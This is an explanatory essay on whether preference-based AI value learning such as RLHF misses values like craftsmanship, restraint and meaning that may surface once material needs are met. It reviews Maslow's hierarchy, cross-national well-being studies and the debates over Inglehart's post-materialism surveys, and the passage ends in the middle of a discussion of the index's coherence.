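# Whether AI Value Learning Captures Values That Surface Only After Material Needs Are Met

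## How AI systems learn values and why scarcity might matter

Value learning is the practice of inferring what people value from their choices, judgments or words, so that an AI system can act on it. Researchers turned to it because nobody knows how to write human values as a program. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, described this difficulty in *New report* (2015), which announced Nate Soares's paper "The value learning problem". A superintelligent machine would do what its program specified, which might match its makers' intentions poorly. Soares therefore discussed ways to build a system that learns what to value, for instance from labelled examples.

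AI systems learn values from examples that come from people, who have limited money, time and safety. Once their basic needs are secure, people may care more about good workmanship, about using less than they could, and about the meaning of what they do. If so, data from people without that security may leave those values out, and an AI system that learns from the data may not learn them.

### From a comparison to a trained model

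The best-known method of value learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. First, developers train a language model to respond to users' questions. Second, they collect preference data, which record which of two or more responses a person (or a model standing in for one) judged better, and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, to score responses. Third, the language model writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

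Comparing responses is appealing largely because judging is easier than writing. Someone who could not write a good sonnet can often pick the better of two. An annotator usually sees a prompt and two responses and marks a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work offered annotators eight grades of preference but trained the reward model only on which response they preferred. As Lambert points out, the preferred response need not be correct, or even good. It only has to be preferred to the other one, so a quality that both responses lack does not show up in the data.

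In an invented example, a user asks how to sew the seams of a cotton dress. Response A explains the fastest method. Response B explains a French seam, which encloses the raw edges of the cloth, takes longer to sew and lasts longer. Of 100 annotators, 73 pick A.

The standard way to turn such picks into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each response has a score s, and that the probability of an annotator choosing A over B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

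P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = s(A) − s(B)

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between the scores gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 2 for A and 1 for B therefore fit the picks about the dress, as do scores of 12 and 11, because only the gap matters.

For each pick, the training procedure takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the current scores give to the annotator's choice, then adjusts the reward model to lower the average of these penalties. When A's score is 1 higher than B's, the penalty is 0.31 for a pick of A and 1.31 for a pick of B. Widening this gap lowers the penalty for the 73 picks of A but raises it for the 27 picks of B, and the average is lowest at a gap of about 1. When the developers then train the language model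 on these scores, it receives a higher score for the fast seam than for the French one, unless something in the prompt gives a reason to prefer the slower method.

RLHF is now one part of a longer process, which Lambert says also includes training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. Some developers skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on preference data. Many use language models instead of people to judge answers. Lambert reports that the mix of human and AI judgments used to train the latest models is unknown, although the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

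Whoever does the judging, the method uses preferences as a stand-in for values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) traces this practice to rational choice theory and statistical decision theory, which came into AI through automated decision-making and reinforcement learning. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 influential papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences in their place. They also classed 53% of the papers as treating values as static, but this figure is uncertain because two readers of the same paper agreed on the question only about half the time.

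Kanwal and Tran also argue that most work on alignment treats preferences as fixed targets, whereas real preferences have layers, change over time, and form partly through people's interactions with technology. If preferences do change in this way, the annotators' living conditions when they made their choices matter.

### Three kinds of scarcity

Material scarcity means lacking the money, safety or time to take basic needs for granted. The worry about preference data conflates these three kinds of scarcity, which can occur separately.

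One way scarcity might matter is through the annotator's own poverty. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on data workers in the United States, describes people who struggle to make ends meet on low wages, with unpaid training and waits between jobs. For *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*, Bansal (2025) spoke to ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a contractor whose workers rate the output of Google's AI products. Workers said pay started at $16 an hour for general raters and $21 for those with specialist knowledge, which is more than data labellers in Nairobi or Bogotá earn. Google told the Guardian that the ratings help it measure its systems and do not directly affect its models, so these accounts are better evidence about working conditions than about what any particular model learned.

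Another version of the worry concerns a society in which nearly everyone must work to live. A well-paid physicist who rates answers about physics is not poor, but may still lose a home or a pension by giving up work, and so may every colleague, neighbour and friend. On this view, the need to earn a living shapes the whole society's habits of judgment. Raising annotators' wages would not remove that influence, and developers could not avoid it by recruiting elsewhere, since no society is free of that need.

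The remaining version is time pressure in the labelling task itself. In the experiments behind *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators spent just under a minute of active time on an average judgment, and explaining their reasoning aloud took roughly another five minutes. Harder material takes longer, and annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) needed about seven minutes to compare two long responses to a deliberately challenging question. The time available is a poor measure of pressure, though. One rater told Bansal that her limit had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of around 500 words each. She felt rushed enough to doubt the quality of her work, even though 15 minutes is far more than the evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* used.

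Annotators can be poor without being rushed, or rushed without being poor, and the two problems need different remedies. Better pay would help with poverty and longer time limits would help with haste, but neither would do much about a society built around paid work.

### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. What people say they value depends on their material security.
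2. Craftsmanship, restraint and meaning gain weight as people become secure.
3. Preference data comes from people under scarcity.
4. Methods fitted to that data miss those values.
5. AI systems should serve those values.

Premise 1 is a general claim about human beings that is much older than language models. It owes most to the psychologist Abraham Maslow and the political scientist Ronald Inglehart. Maslow held that people turn to higher needs once they have satisfied more basic ones. Inglehart argued that people raised in prosperity come to put free speech and a say in politics ahead of order and stable prices.

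Someone could accept premise 1 but reject premise 2, which is narrower. Security might make people care more about free speech or holidays without changing how they feel about workmanship. Craftsmanship here means doing work well for its own sake. Restraint means making, owning or using less than one could, and meaning is the sense that what one does serves something worthwhile. If premise 2 is true, all three are security-dependent values, which are values people are said to stress more once their material needs are met.

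Annotators do not always report their own tastes, which complicates Premise 3. A GlobalLogic worker told Bansal that the job was to choose whichever response best fitted the guidelines. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional annotators who are told to apply a set of preferences follow those instructions or their own values. If they follow the instructions, the circumstances of whoever wrote them may matter more than the annotators' own.

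Premise 4 is that current methods of inferring people's values make too little allowance, or none, for the constraints those people are under. Data from people under constraint need not be misleading if the method allows for the constraint, much as a teacher might allow for a pupil who took an exam with a fever.

Premise 5 is the only moral claim of the five, and no amount of evidence for the others could establish it. It resembles coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. *Positive Alignment* (2026) summarises this as the idea that a superintelligent system should act on what humanity would want if people were wiser, knew more, were less confused and had more time to deliberate, because their current wishes may be mistaken or self-destructive. Premise 5 appeals instead to what people would want if they were materially secure. *Machine Theory of Mind and the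 Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) raises a smaller version of the same puzzle. If someone smokes only because they wrongly believe that smoking barely affects their health, should an AI system help them to smoke, or act on what they would want if they knew better?

The argument also needs premises 1 and 3 to be about the same kind of scarcity. Suppose the best evidence for premise 1 compares rich and poor countries, and the best evidence for premise 3 shows that annotators work in a rush. Each premise would be true of one kind of scarcity, but the conclusion would not follow without evidence that being rushed changes values the way poverty does.

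### One seamstress, three readings

"Gain weight with security" can describe quite different things happening in a person, and an imaginary seamstress helps to tell them apart. She earns $4 per shirt and needs $80 a day for rent and food, so she sews 20 plain shirts a day. A shirt with enclosed seams and hand-finished buttonholes would take twice as long and still earn her $4, so she could make only ten a day and would be $40 short.

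If she were financially secure, she might make fewer and better garments, but she might also keep sewing 20 a day and save the money, or stop sewing. The argument works only if the change goes a particular way often enough to matter, and her story does not show that it does. Someone could ask her today whether, if her rent and food were paid for good, she would rather sew a few fine shirts or many plain ones for extra money.

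On the hidden-value reading, she would pick the fine shirts as soon as she had the money, because she already values quality and only scarcity keeps her from acting on it. An observer who watched her sew plain shirts all day and concluded that she did not care about quality would be wrong, because she sews them for lack of money. De Font-Reaulx points out that, in general, many different values can produce the same behaviour. A shopper who takes a can of anchovies from the shelf may want anchovies, or may want tuna and have misread the can.

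On the changed-weight reading, she hesitates. She has always cared about both money and fine work, but years of coming up short have made extra money matter a great deal to her, so today she would choose the many plain shirts even with her rent paid. After she has been financially secure for some time, money matters less to her relative to the work, and she chooses the fine work instead.

On the new-value reading, the question puzzles her, because she thinks a fine shirt is worth making only if a customer will pay for it. She comes to care about fine work for its own sake only by living in security, with time to look closely at good garments and try making some.

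A developer who wanted an AI system to learn how much the seamstress values craftsmanship would face a different task in each case. If the value is hidden, the information exists now, and the developer might find it by asking better questions or by looking at what the seamstress sews for her own family, when nobody is paying by the piece. If the value's weight changes, her present answers include the value but understate how much it would later matter to her, so the developer would have to predict the shift. If the value is new, her present answers do not contain it, and the evidence would have to come from other people who already live in security or from a theory of how people change.

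Whether a value is hidden or new depends partly on how we define valuing. De Font-Reaulx defines a person's valuation of an outcome as how they would judge it if they encountered it, so people can value things they have never thought about. His example is a scorpion in the bedroom, which he is against even though he has never had to flee one. By this definition, the seamstress already values fine work if seeing a beautifully made shirt once would win her over. The value would be new only if seeing the shirt would not move her and it would take years of a different life to change her mind.

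What premise 5 requires also depends on the reading. If her love of fine work is hidden, an AI system that helped her towards fewer, better shirts would give her what she wants now. If the value is new, the same help would go against her present wishes, and the only justification would be that she would later approve.

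## Maslow's order of needs and how it fared in tests

The best-known form of Premise 1 comes from Maslow's *A Theory of Human Motivation* (1943). Maslow based the theory mostly on clinical experience and offered it as a programme for research, because he thought the field had very little sound data.

Maslow listed five basic needs. The first is physiological needs, including food, water and sleep. The second is safety, which means protection from violence and illness, and a predictable life. The third is love and belonging, and the fourth is esteem, which includes both respect from others and one's own sense of achievement. The fifth is self-actualization, the desire to become everything one is capable of becoming, as when a musician makes music. Maslow argued that someone who lacks food, safety, love and esteem will most probably want food above all, and that once food is reliable, safety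 becomes the strongest want, and so on through the list. Replication Index's *Maslow’s Hierarchy of Needs* (2023), a post on a psychology blog, attributes most of the theory's appeal to the pyramid that now illustrates it, though Maslow's paper contains no pyramid.

Craftsmanship fits Maslow's list fairly well, since it resembles both achievement and self-actualization. Meaning is harder to place. Maslow proposed a separate desire to understand the world, but he also thought people adopt religions and philosophies partly because a coherent world feels safer, which would give an insecure person more reason to look for meaning. Restraint is not on the list.

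### The hungry man's Utopia

In the paper, Maslow anticipates the worry about preference data when he describes a man who is chronically and extremely hungry. The man dreams about food, remembers it and thinks about it. His idea of utopia shrinks to a place with plenty to eat, and he expects that if he had food guaranteed for life, he would be perfectly happy and never want anything more. He may dismiss freedom, love and philosophy as "fripperies" because they do not fill his stomach.

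On Maslow's account, the man's forecast is wrong. Once he has enough to eat, he will start to want safety, then company, and he may forget that he once sneered at love. Suppose he had worked as an annotator while hungry and compared two town budgets, one spent entirely on bread and one spent partly on a library. He would have picked the bread, and a reward model trained on his choices would have scored libraries low. Asking him to describe his ideal life would not have helped much, because hunger had shaped his idea of it too.

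Maslow drew a similar lesson for psychologists, writing that anyone who measures all of a person's goals by behaviour in extreme deprivation "is certainly being blind to many things". But he thought such deprivation was rare. In his view, the average American who complains of hunger is feeling appetite, and experiences life-and-death hunger only by accident, a few times in a lifetime.

This limits how far the passage applies. A rater who earns $16 an hour may worry about the rent, but that is far from starving. It is closer to what Maslow called a safety need, which he believed could dominate a person in the same way, though to a lesser degree. He expected to see safety needs clearly only in emergencies, in neurotic people and among "the economic and social underdogs". In most other adults, he saw them in a preference for secure jobs, savings and insurance.

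The passage also leaves open which of the three readings is right, because Maslow wrote that hunger may make other needs "simply non-existent" or push them into the background. A value that didn't exist during hunger would be new when it appeared, while one in the background could have been hidden or could have counted for less.

### What Maslow conceded

Maslow wrote that most people are partly satisfied and partly unsatisfied in all their needs at once. He thought a person could feel one need before completely satisfying the previous one. He illustrated this with made-up figures for an average citizen, who might be 85% satisfied in physiological needs, 70% in safety, 50% in love, 40% in self-esteem and 10% in self-actualization.

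Maslow also listed exceptions to the order, several of which matter for value learning. Some people create despite deprivation, so a seamstress who sewed fine shirts while behind on her rent would not refute his theory. Others, after something like chronic unemployment, may lose their higher goals permanently, even if they later become secure, and stay content for life with enough food. Maslow also insisted that his theory was about what people want, which they may not act on, but a developer who learns from behaviour sees only their actions.

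Another exception is that people who have never gone hungry tend to underrate food. A man may quit his job to keep his self-respect and then, after starving for six months, be willing to take it back even if he loses that self-respect. Secure people can therefore misjudge what matters to them, just as hungry people do, which is a problem for anyone who would give secure people's judgments special authority.

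All this makes the theory more believable but harder to test, because almost any single life can be made to fit it.

### Three claims in one theory

People who cite Maslow often merge three claims. The first is that people meet their needs in a fixed sequence, starting with food. The second is that higher needs matter less to a person while a lower one is unmet. The third is that a need stops motivating people once they have met it. Maslow put this last claim strongly, writing that a satisfied person has a need for safety only in the sense that a filled bottle has emptiness.

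One of these claims can be true when another is false. The imaginary seamstress might have close friends before she has a month's rent saved, which breaks the order. She might still care less about fine work because of the rent, which is crowding out. Premise 1 depends mainly on crowding out. It does not require a fixed order, and it requires fading only in the mild sense that extra money matters less to her once she has enough.

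In *Maslow Reconsidered* (1976), Mahmoud Wahba and Lawrence Bridwell reviewed the research done by then, much of it on people at work. They found little support for any of the three claims.

The review found ten studies that used factor analysis, a statistical method, to check whether people's answers cluster into Maslow's categories, and three that asked people to rank their needs. Together, these studies only partly supported the hierarchy.

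To test crowding out, researchers had mostly surveyed people once and checked whether those who lacked something also rated it as more important. Many such studies found no clear evidence of this, except for self-actualization. That exception gives little support to premise 1, because self-actualization is at the top of the list and has no higher need to crowd out.

The best way to test whether meeting a need makes it less important and the next one more important is to follow the same people over time. Studies that did this found no support for the idea. One-off surveys found a little support, but Wahba and Bridwell thought it questionable because of problems with the measurements.

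Wahba and Bridwell's review does not rule out Maslow's theory. Few of the employees in these studies can have been short of food, so the results are weak evidence about hungry people. Compton (2018), in *Self-Actualization Myths*, points out that the review did find some people who are motivated more by self-chosen goals than by outside rewards, a distinction Maslow also drew. This finding shows that people differ, but it doesn't show whether security is the reason. Compton also counts a 1993 study by Wicker and colleagues as some support for progression through the needs.

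### Needs and well-being around the world

Louis Tay and Ed Diener tested the theory on a far larger scale in 2011. Using Gallup World Poll answers from 60,865 people in 123 countries, they scored each person on six needs: food and shelter, safety, social support and love, respect, mastery, and autonomy. They compared these scores with people's overall ratings of their lives, and with their positive and negative feelings, as three measures of well-being.

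People's ratings of their lives were most closely tied to food and shelter, and their positive feelings to social support and respect. Negative feelings were most closely tied to food and shelter, respect and autonomy. People tended to meet their needs for food and safety before the others, much as Maslow expected. But meeting a need was associated with higher well-being largely regardless of whether the person had met the others, even after Tay and Diener adjusted for household income. For example, among people who lacked food, those with someone to rely on generally felt better than those without.

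Martin and Hill (2012), in *Life Satisfaction, Self-Determination, and Consumption Adequacy at the Bottom of the Pyramid*, found a pattern closer to Maslow's. They studied more than 77,000 people in 51 of the world's poorest countries. Greater autonomy went with greater life satisfaction among people whose basic needs were met, but made little difference among the rest. A Macmillan textbook figure on this result, *When Do Higher Needs Matter?*, has a caption that concludes "Maslow was right".

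The two results may be compatible. Tay and Diener's pattern describes rich and poor countries together, while Martin and Hill looked only at places where severe deprivation is common. Maslow expected other needs to drop away under severe deprivation.

Ng and Diener (2014), in *What Matters to the Rich and the Poor?*, found that money was more strongly linked to well-being in rich countries than in poor ones, the opposite of what one might expect if money mattered less to people who had enough of it. One explanation they offered is that people in poor rural areas can sometimes get food and shelter through barter or farming, whereas a comfortable life in a rich country takes money (also reported in Dawn's *Money matters for well being*, 2014). Autonomy mattered in both rich and poor countries. The study's data came from more than 838,000 people in 158 countries between 2005 and 2011, according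 to a news report reposted by If Only Singaporeans (2014).

These three studies measured what correlates with well-being, which can differ from what people prioritize. A starving woman may be happier because she has a friend and still give up an evening with that friend for a meal. A rich man's satisfaction may rise and fall with his bank balance even though he would take a large pay cut to build boats. Premise 1 is about such choices, which none of these studies measured.

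Still, if friendship makes hungry people happier, they probably value it already, at least on de Font-Reaulx's broad definition of valuing. For friendship, the hidden-value and changed-weight readings therefore look more plausible than the new-value one. But the survey data cannot rule out the reverse cause, that cheerful people find it easier to make friends.

### The renovated pyramid

In the most developed defence of Maslow, *Renovating the Pyramid of Needs*, Kenrick, Griskevicius and colleagues (2010) keep the hierarchy but reinterpret it. They argue that Maslow conflated three questions: what a motive evolved to do, when it appears as a person grows up, and which motive takes priority at a given moment. The answers can differ. Sexual desire, which Maslow grouped with hunger, does not appear until adolescence, and wanting other people's esteem can lead someone to suppress hunger.

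Kenrick and colleagues reject the claim that earlier needs fade once they are met. In their version the needs overlap, because later motives add to earlier ones without replacing them. Well-fed adults still think a great deal about food, and popular students still feel rejection keenly.

They still hold that urgent needs crowd out other concerns, but they say this depends on the immediate situation. Someone at lunch with the boss will stop thinking about status if a scorpion crawls up their leg, but probably not if it is an ant and the boss has just mentioned a promotion. If scarcity works the same way, it changes which values people attend to, and the change could reverse quickly once the threat has gone. A developer could then learn more from the same people on a calmer day. This account does not support the idea that some values take years of security to form.

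Kenrick and colleagues also remove self-actualization from the top of the pyramid and replace it with finding a partner, keeping one and raising children. They argue that creative work needs no separate motive because it earns people status and attracts partners, even when the artist has no such aim. If so, there is less reason to expect craftsmanship to emerge only after people are secure, since poor people want status too. They also discuss a proposed general drive to master problems, which they think would probably appear very early in childhood if it exists. A commentary in the same journal issue, *What Happened to Self-Actualization?* (2010), welcomed the revision but called it premature to reduce self-actualization to status and reproduction.

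### Evidence from the pandemic and after

The COVID-19 pandemic threatened the health and income of a whole population at once, which made it a rough natural test of crowding out. Suh, Horvitz and colleagues (2020), in *Population-Scale Study of Human Needs During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, sorted more than 35 billion searches on Microsoft's Bing into categories based on Maslow's. About 9% of the searches matched at least one need. To remove seasonal patterns, the researchers compared the change in each need's share of searches during 2020 with the change over the same months of 2019:

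change = log₂(share after / share before, in 2020) − log₂(share after / share before, in 2019)

The result is 1 if a need's share doubled in 2020 and stayed flat in 2019, and −1 if it halved in 2020 instead. Searches for physiological and safety needs rose steeply during the pandemic, while several kinds of search related to learning and self-actualization fell.

More ordinary explanations could also account for what looks like crowding out. The self-actualization category included weddings, which people were postponing anyway. Because shares must sum to 100%, a surge in health searches lowers the share of everything else even if nobody loses interest in it. Suh and colleagues also caution that they measured needs as expressed in searches, and that some changes reflect activity moving online, such as grocery shopping when shops closed. A system that inferred values from those searches alone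 could easily mistake the effects of a lockdown for a change in values.

Pawsey, Cramer and DeBlock (2023), in *Life satisfaction and Maslow's hierarchy of needs*, analysed World Values Survey answers from 69,000 people in 48 countries, collected between 2017 and 2020. Among individuals, satisfaction with money and health predicted life satisfaction, as did the importance they gave to family, friends, work and leisure. Between countries, only satisfaction with money predicted it. Pawsey and colleagues regard the results as support for Maslow, but a theory in which all these things matter at the same time, in no particular order, would predict the individual results equally well.

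### What is left for premise 1

Premise 1 is still defensible if it claims less than Maslow did. Severe deprivation plausibly narrows what people think about and ask for, and people tend to secure food and safety before much else. The tests provide much less evidence that ordinary insecurity, such as an annotator's worry about rent, stops people caring about love, autonomy or good work. They also don't show that people adopt new values in a predictable order as they become secure.

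Most of this evidence is indirect, because the largest studies measured satisfaction. To test premise 1 more directly, researchers can make people choose between values and compare the choices of those who grew up with more security to the choices of those who grew up with less. Inglehart, who took the idea of a hierarchy from Maslow, built his surveys around such choices.

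## Post-materialism surveys: what they measure and what they show

In *The Silent Revolution in Europe* (1971), Inglehart proposed that the long economic boom after the Second World War was changing what western Europeans wanted from politics. He based this on two hypotheses, which he later stated separately.

The scarcity hypothesis is that people place the highest value on their most pressing needs. They put food, money and safety first when these are scarce, and give more weight to belonging, esteem, self-expression and beauty when they can take them for granted. Inglehart (2007), in *Postmaterialist Values and the Shift from Survival to Self-Expression Values*, likened this to diminishing marginal utility, the economic principle that an extra unit of something is worth less to a person who already has plenty. He also held that virtually everyone wants freedom and autonomy, even people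 who put other things first, so the hypothesis is a form of the changed-weight reading.

The socialization hypothesis is that people's basic values mostly reflect the conditions they grew up in and change little in adulthood. If so, a society's values change mainly because older people die and younger people, raised in different conditions, take their place.

### An adult who suddenly becomes secure

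Suppose the imaginary seamstress grew up poor and, at 40, inherits a house and a pension. If only the scarcity hypothesis is true, her priorities should shift as soon as she feels safe. If the socialization hypothesis is also true, her priorities should mostly stay the same, and the change should appear instead in a daughter who grows up in the house. Inglehart's own example was a miser who lived through hardship as a child and went on "accumulating frantically" long after he had enough.

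Inglehart thought it would be ridiculous to claim that nobody's basic values change after childhood. He held only that change becomes less likely. He mentioned a conscientious objector in a starvation experiment who gradually lost interest in social welfare work after some weeks on very little food. He also expected a recession to shift everyone's survey answers towards material goals until the economy recovered.

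The difference matters for preference data because annotators who moved into secure, well-paid jobs might soon judge responses differently if only present scarcity shapes values. If upbringing matters more, a pay rise would change their judgments little, and a developer who wanted judgments shaped by security would have to recruit people who grew up secure.

Inglehart used "security" to mean the feeling that one can take survival for granted, which depends on welfare provision and safety from violence as well as on income. For example, he did not expect to find especially many post-materialists in Kuwait, despite its oil wealth, because incomes there were unequal and the government was ineffective.

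### Choosing two goals out of four

In February and March 1970, interviewers asked about 10,400 people in six countries which two of these goals seemed most desirable to them:

- maintaining order in the nation
- giving the people more say in important political decisions
- fighting rising prices
- protecting freedom of speech

Inglehart classed people who chose order and prices as materialists, and people who chose free speech and more say as post-materialists (at first he called the two types "acquisitive" and "post-bourgeois"). Anyone who chose one goal of each kind was mixed. To compare groups, researchers usually subtract one percentage from the other:

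index = % post-materialists − % materialists

A group with 40% materialists and 11% post-materialists therefore scores −29, whatever the other 49% chose.

Other questions in the survey showed that most people favoured all four goals. Inglehart made them choose because politics sometimes forces a choice, and he wanted to know which goals they would put first. Someone the index classes as materialist may therefore still care a great deal about free speech. A reward model fitted to picks between two responses has the same limitation, since both record only relative preferences.

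Inglehart soon added two more sets of four goals, for a total of twelve. The new materialist goals are economic growth, strong defence forces, a stable economy and fighting crime. The new post-materialist goals are more say at work and in the community, a less impersonal society, a society where ideas count for more than money, and more beautiful cities and countryside. People choose two goals from each set. Choosing the goal about beautiful cities turned out not to correlate with choosing either type, so researchers often leave it out and score people from 0 to 5 by how many of the other post-materialist goals they choose. The longer list makes the score less sensitive to a passing worry about any one goal.

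### Young and old in 1970

The table gives the percentage of materialists, then of post-materialists, in Inglehart's first survey.

| Country | All ages | Aged 65 and over | Aged 16 to 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 30 / 17 | 44 / 5 | 20 / 29 |
| Belgium | 32 / 14 | 45 / 2 | 19 / 26 |
| Italy | 35 / 13 | 54 / 4 | 18 / 28 |
| France | 38 / 11 | 50 / 2 | 21 / 20 |
| West Germany | 43 / 10 | 56 / 2 | 21 / 23 |
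| Britain | 36 / 8 | 50 / 5 | 25 / 14 |

Materialists outnumbered post-materialists in every country, but among the youngest people they did so only in France, by a single point, and in Britain.

Britain had been the richest of the six countries before the war, but afterwards its economy grew only about half as fast as the others on average. Inglehart therefore predicted that older Britons would be more post-materialist than other Europeans of their age, and younger Britons less so than most. The results supported the prediction about younger Britons. Only 14% of the youngest were post-materialists, compared with 20% to 29% in the other countries. The prediction about older Britons is much harder to judge, because so few people over 65 were post-materialists in any country. Britain's 5% only tied with the Netherlands.

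An age gap in a single year could also have a simpler cause. People may grow more materialist as they take on mortgages and children. If so, the young people of 1970 would have come to resemble their parents, and society as a whole would have stayed the same.

### The same generations, 36 years on

*Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (Inglehart, 2008) tracked generations, each born within about a decade, through repeated surveys in the six countries. Each survey sampled different people from those generations. If ageing made people more materialist, each generation's post-materialism score should have fallen over the years. Scores moved up and down with the economy, but there was no overall fall, and most generations ended slightly more post-materialist than they began.

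Meanwhile, the index for the six countries as a whole rose from −29 at the start of the 1970s to +2 in 2006, according to *Critiques and Counter-Critiques of the Postmaterialism Thesis*, a review of the evidence and the long dispute over it by Paul Abramson, a political scientist who often wrote with Inglehart. Between 1970 and 1992, about 40% of the adult population was replaced and the index rose 19 points. In earlier work, Abramson and Inglehart calculated that it would have risen only two points if no one had died or come of age.

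These steady scores do not prove that upbringing was the cause. A person's age is the survey year minus their birth year, so age, survey year and generation cannot vary independently. Suppose that growing a year older lowers a person's score by one point, while each passing year raises everyone's by one point. The two effects cancel, so each generation's score stays level and the young still score higher than the old, just as if each generation had kept the values of its youth. Shively made this objection in a 1991 review of one of Inglehart's books. Abramson and Inglehart accepted the logic but replied that someone would have to explain what had offset ageing for so long. Rising prosperity is one possible explanation, and it would fit the scarcity hypothesis without requiring the socialization hypothesis, but its effect would have had to keep matching that of ageing through both booms and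 recessions.

The shift had slowed by 2006. All the generations born after the war scored about +5, and the two youngest were slightly less post-materialist than the two before them. Inglehart put this down to stagnant real incomes for most people, cuts to the welfare state and high youth unemployment. This fits his theory, which implies that the shift should stop when children no longer grow up more secure than their parents did.

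Comparisons between countries show the same pattern. In the surveys Inglehart reported in 2008, materialists outnumbered post-materialists by 55 to 1 in Pakistan, while in Sweden post-materialists led by 5 to 1. Across the countries, the correlation between national income per head and the average score was 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. But Pakistan and Sweden differ in religion, schooling and political history as well as wealth.

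### Schooling as a rival explanation

Abramson counted 48 critiques of the theory published between 1973 and 2007, and 18 replies by Inglehart and his colleagues. He is well informed but not neutral, since he co-wrote several of the replies.

Duch and Taylor (1993), in *Postmaterialism and the Economic Condition*, argued that education explains the age gap better than security in youth does. They reasoned that people learn to appreciate democratic principles, such as free speech and a say in government, through years of education. Younger Europeans had more schooling than older ones. In Inglehart's 1970 sample, 77% of the youngest French group had gone beyond primary school, compared with 30% of the oldest.

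Duch and Taylor used surveys from eight western European countries between 1973 and 1984. They applied regression, which estimates how strongly each factor is associated with an outcome when the others are held constant. The factors included respondents' age, education and income, and the state of the national economy both when they were about 11 and at the time of the survey. On a standard scale where 0 means no link, education scored 0.30 among individuals and inflation at the time of the survey scored −0.16. National income in the respondent's youth scored −0.03, which is tiny and in the opposite direction from what Inglehart predicted. After Duch and Taylor accounted for education and current inflation, the differences between generations nearly disappeared.

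Abramson and Inglehart replied that the analysis left out everyone born before 1939, the people who had suffered the worst scarcity. Duch and Taylor then added older people and reported that this made little difference. Abramson and Inglehart also argued that long schooling is a sign of a secure childhood, because better-off families keep their children in education. They found that better-educated people were more post-materialist even among Germans and Italians who had gone to school under Hitler and Mussolini, when schools were unlikely to teach students to value free speech.

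They later analyzed surveys from the 1970s that had asked people about their parents. In six countries, family background explained more of the variation in values than a person's own education did. Another critic, Warwick, objected that this result came entirely from an unusual statistical choice, forcing the fitted line through zero.

Duch and Taylor's measure of security in youth is weak. They gave everyone of the same age in the same country the same figure, so a banker's child and a labourer's child counted as equally secure. They measured education for each person, which made it more likely to show a link with values. When they compared whole generations instead of individuals, education no longer had a statistically significant link with values, but neither did economic conditions in youth.

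Inglehart's first survey also poses a difficulty for their view. Young West Germans and young Britons had almost the same schooling in 1970, with 48% and 47% having gone beyond primary school, yet 23% of the Germans were post-materialists, compared with 14% of the Britons. The German economy had grown much faster. This is only one pair of countries and a crude measure of schooling, but the gap is hard to explain by education alone.

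Inglehart's theory had difficulty explaining the Soviet Union. Duch and Taylor reported that 11% of people in its European part were post-materialists in 1990, not far behind Italy's 14%, despite serious economic trouble. Across five age groups, those who had grown up during slower economic growth were more post-materialist, with a correlation of −0.96. Inglehart answered that communist governments had provided security in other ways, through safe jobs, low rents and subsidised food. Duch and Taylor objected that this made the theory impossible to refute. Their objection was reasonable, because he could find some form of security in almost any country with many post-materialists. But their correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on only five points and the economy had kept growing, though more slowly, so the youngest group still grew up in a richer country than the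 oldest.

Education and a secure childhood probably both contribute to post-materialist values, but we cannot tell from these surveys how much each contributes. If education matters much more, premise 1 is doubtful, because a well-educated annotator who worries about the rent might rank free speech as highly as a financially secure one would.

### The trouble with prices

One of the four goals mentions inflation, which can change sharply from year to year. Inglehart plotted the inflation rate alongside each generation's scores and found that the scores tracked it closely, falling as inflation rose. In Japan, Flanagan found that the share of materialists fell from 38% in 1976 to 14% in 1980, too large a change for births and deaths to explain in four years.

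The four goals include prices but not jobs. Clarke and Dutt analysed surveys from 1976 to 1986 and argued in 1991 that this omission had produced much of the apparent shift towards post-materialism in Europe. A steelworker in the early 1980s who had stopped worrying about inflation and started worrying about redundancy would no longer choose prices. Since he could not choose jobs, he might pick more say in government, perhaps because he disliked what the government was doing. The index would then record him as less materialist even though he had become less secure.

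Inglehart and Abramson answered with a longer run of data, from 1970 to 1992. In their analysis, inflation lowered post-materialist scores as expected, but unemployment had no effect.

In an experiment published in 1999, Clarke and colleagues gave some people in Canada and Germany the usual list and others a list with "creating more jobs" in place of fighting rising prices. In Canada, the usual list produced more post-materialists, presumably because people who were not worried about inflation had no economic goal to choose. Inglehart and Abramson objected that surveys taken over a year or two cannot explain a trend of several decades. They also compared east and west in the German data. Unemployment in the east was 19%, more than twice the western rate. If joblessness pushed people towards post-materialist answers, the east should have had more post-materialists, but it had fewer, at 9%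 compared with 16% in the west.

That comparison is some evidence against the claim that unemployment created the trend, although eastern and western Germans had also lived under very different governments. The percentages themselves are still doubtful, because the number of materialists a survey finds depends on whether its list includes the material worry people have that year. An AI system that learned priorities from such a question would need to know the other options on the list and the price of basic goods at the time.

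### One value or several?

Davis and Davenport asked in 1999 whether the index measures a coherent value. If it does, someone who chooses free speech first should be more likely than others to choose more say in government second. Using American surveys, they found that a person's first choice did not predict the second, and concluded that people were in effect answering at random.

Inglehart and Abramson replied that this test assumes all four goals are equally popular. Suppose, as an invented example, that order and prices each attract 35% of first choices, and that free speech and more say attract 15% each. If people had no coherent values and picked their second goal from the remaining three in proportion to popularity, only 18% of those who chose free speech first would then choose more say (15 out of the remaining 85). A survey result of 33% would therefore be nearly twice what chance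 produces, though it would look random to someone expecting one in three.

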